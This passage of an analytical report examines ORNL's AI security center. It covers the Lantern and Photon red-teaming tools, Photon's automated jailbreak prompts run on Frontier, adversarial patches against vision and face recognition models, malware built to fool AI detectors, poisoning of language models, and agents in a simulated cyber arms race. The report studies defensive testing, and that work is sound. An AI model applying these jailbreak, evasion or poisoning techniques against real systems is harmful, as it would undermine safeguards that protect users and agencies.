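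The remark and the Air Force project are compatible if Begoli meant that the laboratory does not build targeting systems or advise on their use. The rest of his answer supports this reading. He went on to worry that nobody knew how to harden AI, and that it might fail in combat when it was needed and could cause collateral damage. He said that he and Sadovnik were not experts in defense systems, but that these problems were the same everywhere. Sadovnik then gave a military example, saying that a patch a person would barely notice can make a tank look like a school bus to a computer. On this reading, the center tests whether the patch would fool an aircraft's vision system and leaves decisions about the aircraft's use to the Air Force.

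The web page is harder to reconcile with the remark, because it says the center develops AI for geospatial analysis as well as testing it. A battlefield assessment might be a map of flooded roads, but it might also help someone choose a target. Either the page uses the phrase loosely or the center's work has become more directly tied to combat since 2024. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since the Air Force project was already a move toward such work.

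The difference between testing a weapon and building one also matters less than it may seem, because an air force will use a targeting system more readily once an independent laboratory has found it hard to fool. Sadovnik more or less accepted this. When another reporter pressed him about precision in targeting, he switched to self-driving cars as a safer example of the same problem and said that work like the center's could make AI secure enough for "those types of applications". He later said that he did not know who would use the results, but that he wanted any user's AI to stay within its bounds.

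## What has the center produced that its partners can use?

When the center opened, ORNL promised that its research would give federal partners "greater assurance" that the AI tools they adopt are reliable and can withstand attack. The center's two main products serve that purpose. Lantern helps a person work out a single attack on a model by hand, and Photon runs thousands of attacks automatically on the Frontier supercomputer. GovCIO Media reported that the center was working with its partners to spread both tools across government.

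### Lantern

Five ORNL researchers, including Begoli and Sadovnik, described the first tool in February 2025 in a journal of the Defense Department's information center for cybersecurity. *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) argues that academic tests do not resemble real attacks. Researchers usually run an attack on many images and report how often the model gets them wrong, but a real attacker may need to get only one image past one model. For example, someone who wants to avoid being matched to a photograph in a database can keep changing the attack's settings until the altered picture fools the model and still looks natural.

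Lantern lets a tester upload an image, choose a model and an attack, and optionally mark the part of the image that the attack may change. It then shows the original, the altered version and the difference between them, and the tester can adjust the settings and try again.

In one example, the researchers tried to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. They call the attack a success, although they write that the model labeled the altered image a minivan, presumably a slip for "sports car". In the other example, they attacked a face recognition model. Some of the stronger standard attacks left noise that a person would notice, but some tuning made the changes much harder to see. Testing only with the standard settings could therefore overstate a model's safety against a patient attacker.

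However, an agency cannot tell from two well-chosen examples how often a model would fail. It would need failure rates to choose between two face recognition systems, for example, and Young and colleagues suggest adding another tool, Armory, to provide more such figures. Lantern also shows that a model fails but not why, so GovCIO Media's report that Lantern will give insight into how models make decisions seems overstated.

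Lantern's attacks come mainly from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of more than 30 evasion attacks that works with all the major types of machine learning software. Lantern adds a visual interface to the library, and a developer can add a new attack with a few lines of code. An agency with good programmers could use the library directly, so Lantern probably helps most when testers know the subject but don't know how to code. DARPA paid for part of the library, but not necessarily for Lantern. Young and colleagues do not explain how an agency can get a copy of Lantern.

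### How Photon searches for weaknesses

In June 2025 Begoli's team was preparing to release Photon "in the coming months". The trade publication ExecutiveGov covered Photon on 25 March 2026.

ORNL's researchers adapted Photon from DeepHyper, software that searches for good settings for a neural network. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of DeepHyper's original use. The researchers used it to look for an efficient way to spread a model's training across many processors. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The search ran on 128 of Frontier's nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Each trial used 16 nodes, so eight could run at once, and DeepHyper used the results so far to choose which settings to try next.

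Photon reverses this search to look for the settings that harm a model most. ORNL says Photon starts with attacks from the scientific literature, runs them against the target, and refines the ones that work while still looking for worse weaknesses elsewhere. Many attacks run at once and exchange results directly, without a central manager, so a success in one quickly redirects the others. The search ends when the model's performance stops getting worse.

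At that point the search has stopped finding improvements, but the model may still be insecure. A search that starts from published attacks could stop without finding an unrelated, unpublished weakness. An agency should therefore treat the results of a finished run as a list of known problems, not as proof that the model is secure.

ORNL also claims that running different attacks in parallel sets Photon apart from every other known approach. That is hard to believe, because parallel testing is routine in computing. Sharing results between attacks is a more plausible advantage.

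### Photon's speed

ORNL reports that Photon can run 60,000 "jailbreak" prompts an hour. These prompts are meant to make an AI system do something its developer has blocked. ORNL also reports that Photon keeps 1,920 graphics processors, about 5 percent of Frontier's total, more than 95 percent busy.

If both figures describe the same run, Photon handles about 31 prompts per processor per hour (60,000 ÷ 1,920 = 31.25), or one every 115 seconds. The rate per processor may be low because a large model can need several processors to answer one prompt. If each copy of the model used eight processors, 240 copies would be running, and each would handle a prompt about every 14 seconds. But the two figures may not describe the same run. ORNL gives them separately, and the second might describe the underlying search software performing some other task.

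According to ORNL, human testers could take years to get similar results. Suppose a tester needs five minutes to write a prompt and read the answer, and works 2,000 hours a year. One person would then need two and a half years to try the 60,000 prompts that Photon runs in an hour, but a team of ten would need only three months. A skilled team would also try fewer prompts, because it would drop the unpromising ones much earlier.

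Both of ORNL's figures measure speed, and neither shows how many serious flaws Photon has found or how many of them anyone has fixed. If 600 prompts in an hour succeeded, they might reveal 600 weaknesses or 600 versions of one weakness. The second is a real possibility, since Photon deliberately concentrates on whatever is already working. To judge the tool, an agency would want to know:

- which models the center tested, and what share of the prompts worked;
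- how many distinct flaws these revealed, and how serious they were;
- how many flaws remained after the developer tried to fix them.

ORNL's announcement contains none of this, and no technical paper on Photon has turned up.

Speed helps an agency that has only a month to deploy a system, as in Begoli's example. But ORNL's only detailed example is jailbreaking, which mostly concerns language models. The Air Force's announced interest is in autonomous vehicles, and no source reports that anyone has used Photon on an aircraft's vision or flight software. Lantern's published examples are closer to the Air Force's interest.

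An agency with a sensitive model would also need to know where the test can run. Frontier mainly serves open science, though ORNL has a security framework, CITADEL, for processing protected data on it. ORNL has not said whether Photon works within CITADEL.

### Cyber defense

The center's researchers test AI-based cyber defenses in ORNL's Cybersecurity Operations Research Range, which ORNL describes as a realistic testbed for simulating malware and large-scale network activity. The range lets researchers see how a defensive product performs under attack without endangering a working network. Homeland Security could use such testing, but no source says that it has, and ORNL has published no results from the center's tests there.

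Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that the laboratory had shown that malware can be built to trick an AI detector into treating it as harmless. The attacker changes the malware and not the detector's training data, unlike in his example of the poisoned PDF files. He did not say which detector the researchers fooled or how often. In ORNL's *AI for national security*, he describes preventing this kind of failure as part of the center's work.

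Related research uses AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions on their own, to defend networks. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in Cyberwheel, a simulated network. They first trained an attacking agent with no opponent, then trained a defending agent against it, and continued by retraining each agent in turn against the improved version of the other. Each side learned to cope with the other's improvements through retraining alone.

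This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but the result is a graph of the agents' scores in a simulation and does not show how either agent would do on a real network. Oesch and colleagues also warn that defenders may not be able to adapt in time if AI can invent attacks in minutes or seconds. They thought a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away. That estimate already looks much too long, which makes their warning more urgent.

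They add that an AI defender can be attacked too. In an experiment they cite, other researchers detected that an intruder was a language model and changed the system's responses to make the attack fail. The same method could work against a defender, so an agency that buys an AI defense needs to test how well the AI resists attack as well as how well it protects the system.

Cyberwheel is on ORNL's page on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so a partner can try it without commissioning anything. It is unclear whether the center produced it. Hutchins speaks for Photon in ORNL's announcement, and Sadovnik co-wrote two earlier papers in the same line of research, but the 2025 paper does not mention the center.

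### Faces and deepfakes

The center has another demonstration against face recognition systems besides the altered photograph of Begoli. Begoli also told the reporters that Sadovnik had T-shirts with a logo that can confuse these systems. A shirt is in some ways more worrying than an altered photograph, because the attacker does not need to tamper with a document. But Begoli gave no success rate for either, and neither demonstration shows how a border agency could stop the attack.

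In another demonstration, Sudarshan Srinivasan of ORNL turned a YouTube video of Begoli into a deepfake, a realistic fake video that combined the two men's faces and voices. Making it took two and a half hours and cost $20. Begoli guessed that detecting such a fake would take months and cost $100,000. That gap helps explain why he told ORNL's magazine that public education might be the most effective defense so far. An agency could use the demonstration to train its staff, but it would still need a detector.

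ORNL's *AI for national security* also credits "ORNL-led technology" with helping to assess building damage in Ukraine and Gaza. The center may be referring to this kind of work when it says "battlefield assessments", which would make that phrase less alarming. But the article does not attribute the work to the center, and other ORNL groups also analyze satellite images.

### Very small models

The center's TinyML work, at the opposite extreme from Photon, puts small models on devices. GovCIO Media lists surveillance drones and long-term sensor networks as uses. A sensor that has to run for years on a battery cannot send everything it records to a distant computer, so it helps if a model on the device can pick out the data worth sending.

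Models on tiny chips are hard to secure because many defenses against deceptive inputs need extra computation that the chip can't provide, and because an enemy may capture the device and study the model at leisure. ORNL says that the center's small models "remain robust under adversarial pressure", but it has not published test results to support this. The Air Force and Homeland Security both use drones and sensors, but no source names either as a partner in this work.

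### Who paid for the research

Young and colleagues acknowledge funding from ORNL's Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program, so the laboratory itself chose to fund Lantern. Such acknowledgements are the best public evidence of who paid for research. Partners may have contributed indirectly through overheads, but that would not make them sponsors.

Oesch and colleagues prepared their paper under ORNL's Emerging and Cyber Security Technologies initiative and name no outside sponsor. Both papers carry a notice that UT-Battelle wrote them under its contract with the Energy Department. The notice is little help in determining who paid for the work, because work for other agencies goes through the same contract.

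Begoli has mentioned a third paper, in which his colleagues poisoned language models so that they misclassified certain texts. Brogan's biography in the Lantern article says he has contributed to government advisory panels and White House reports. Those contributions may be useful to agencies, but they are hard to trace to the center.

Not all of ORNL's research on AI security belongs to the center. The Department of Energy's *SelfGrader* (2026) summarizes a method for detecting jailbreak prompts from a language model's own internal scores. Olivera Kotevska leads ORNL's part of that project, and the department's AI for Science program provides the funding. The subject is very close to Photon's, but nothing connects the project to the center.
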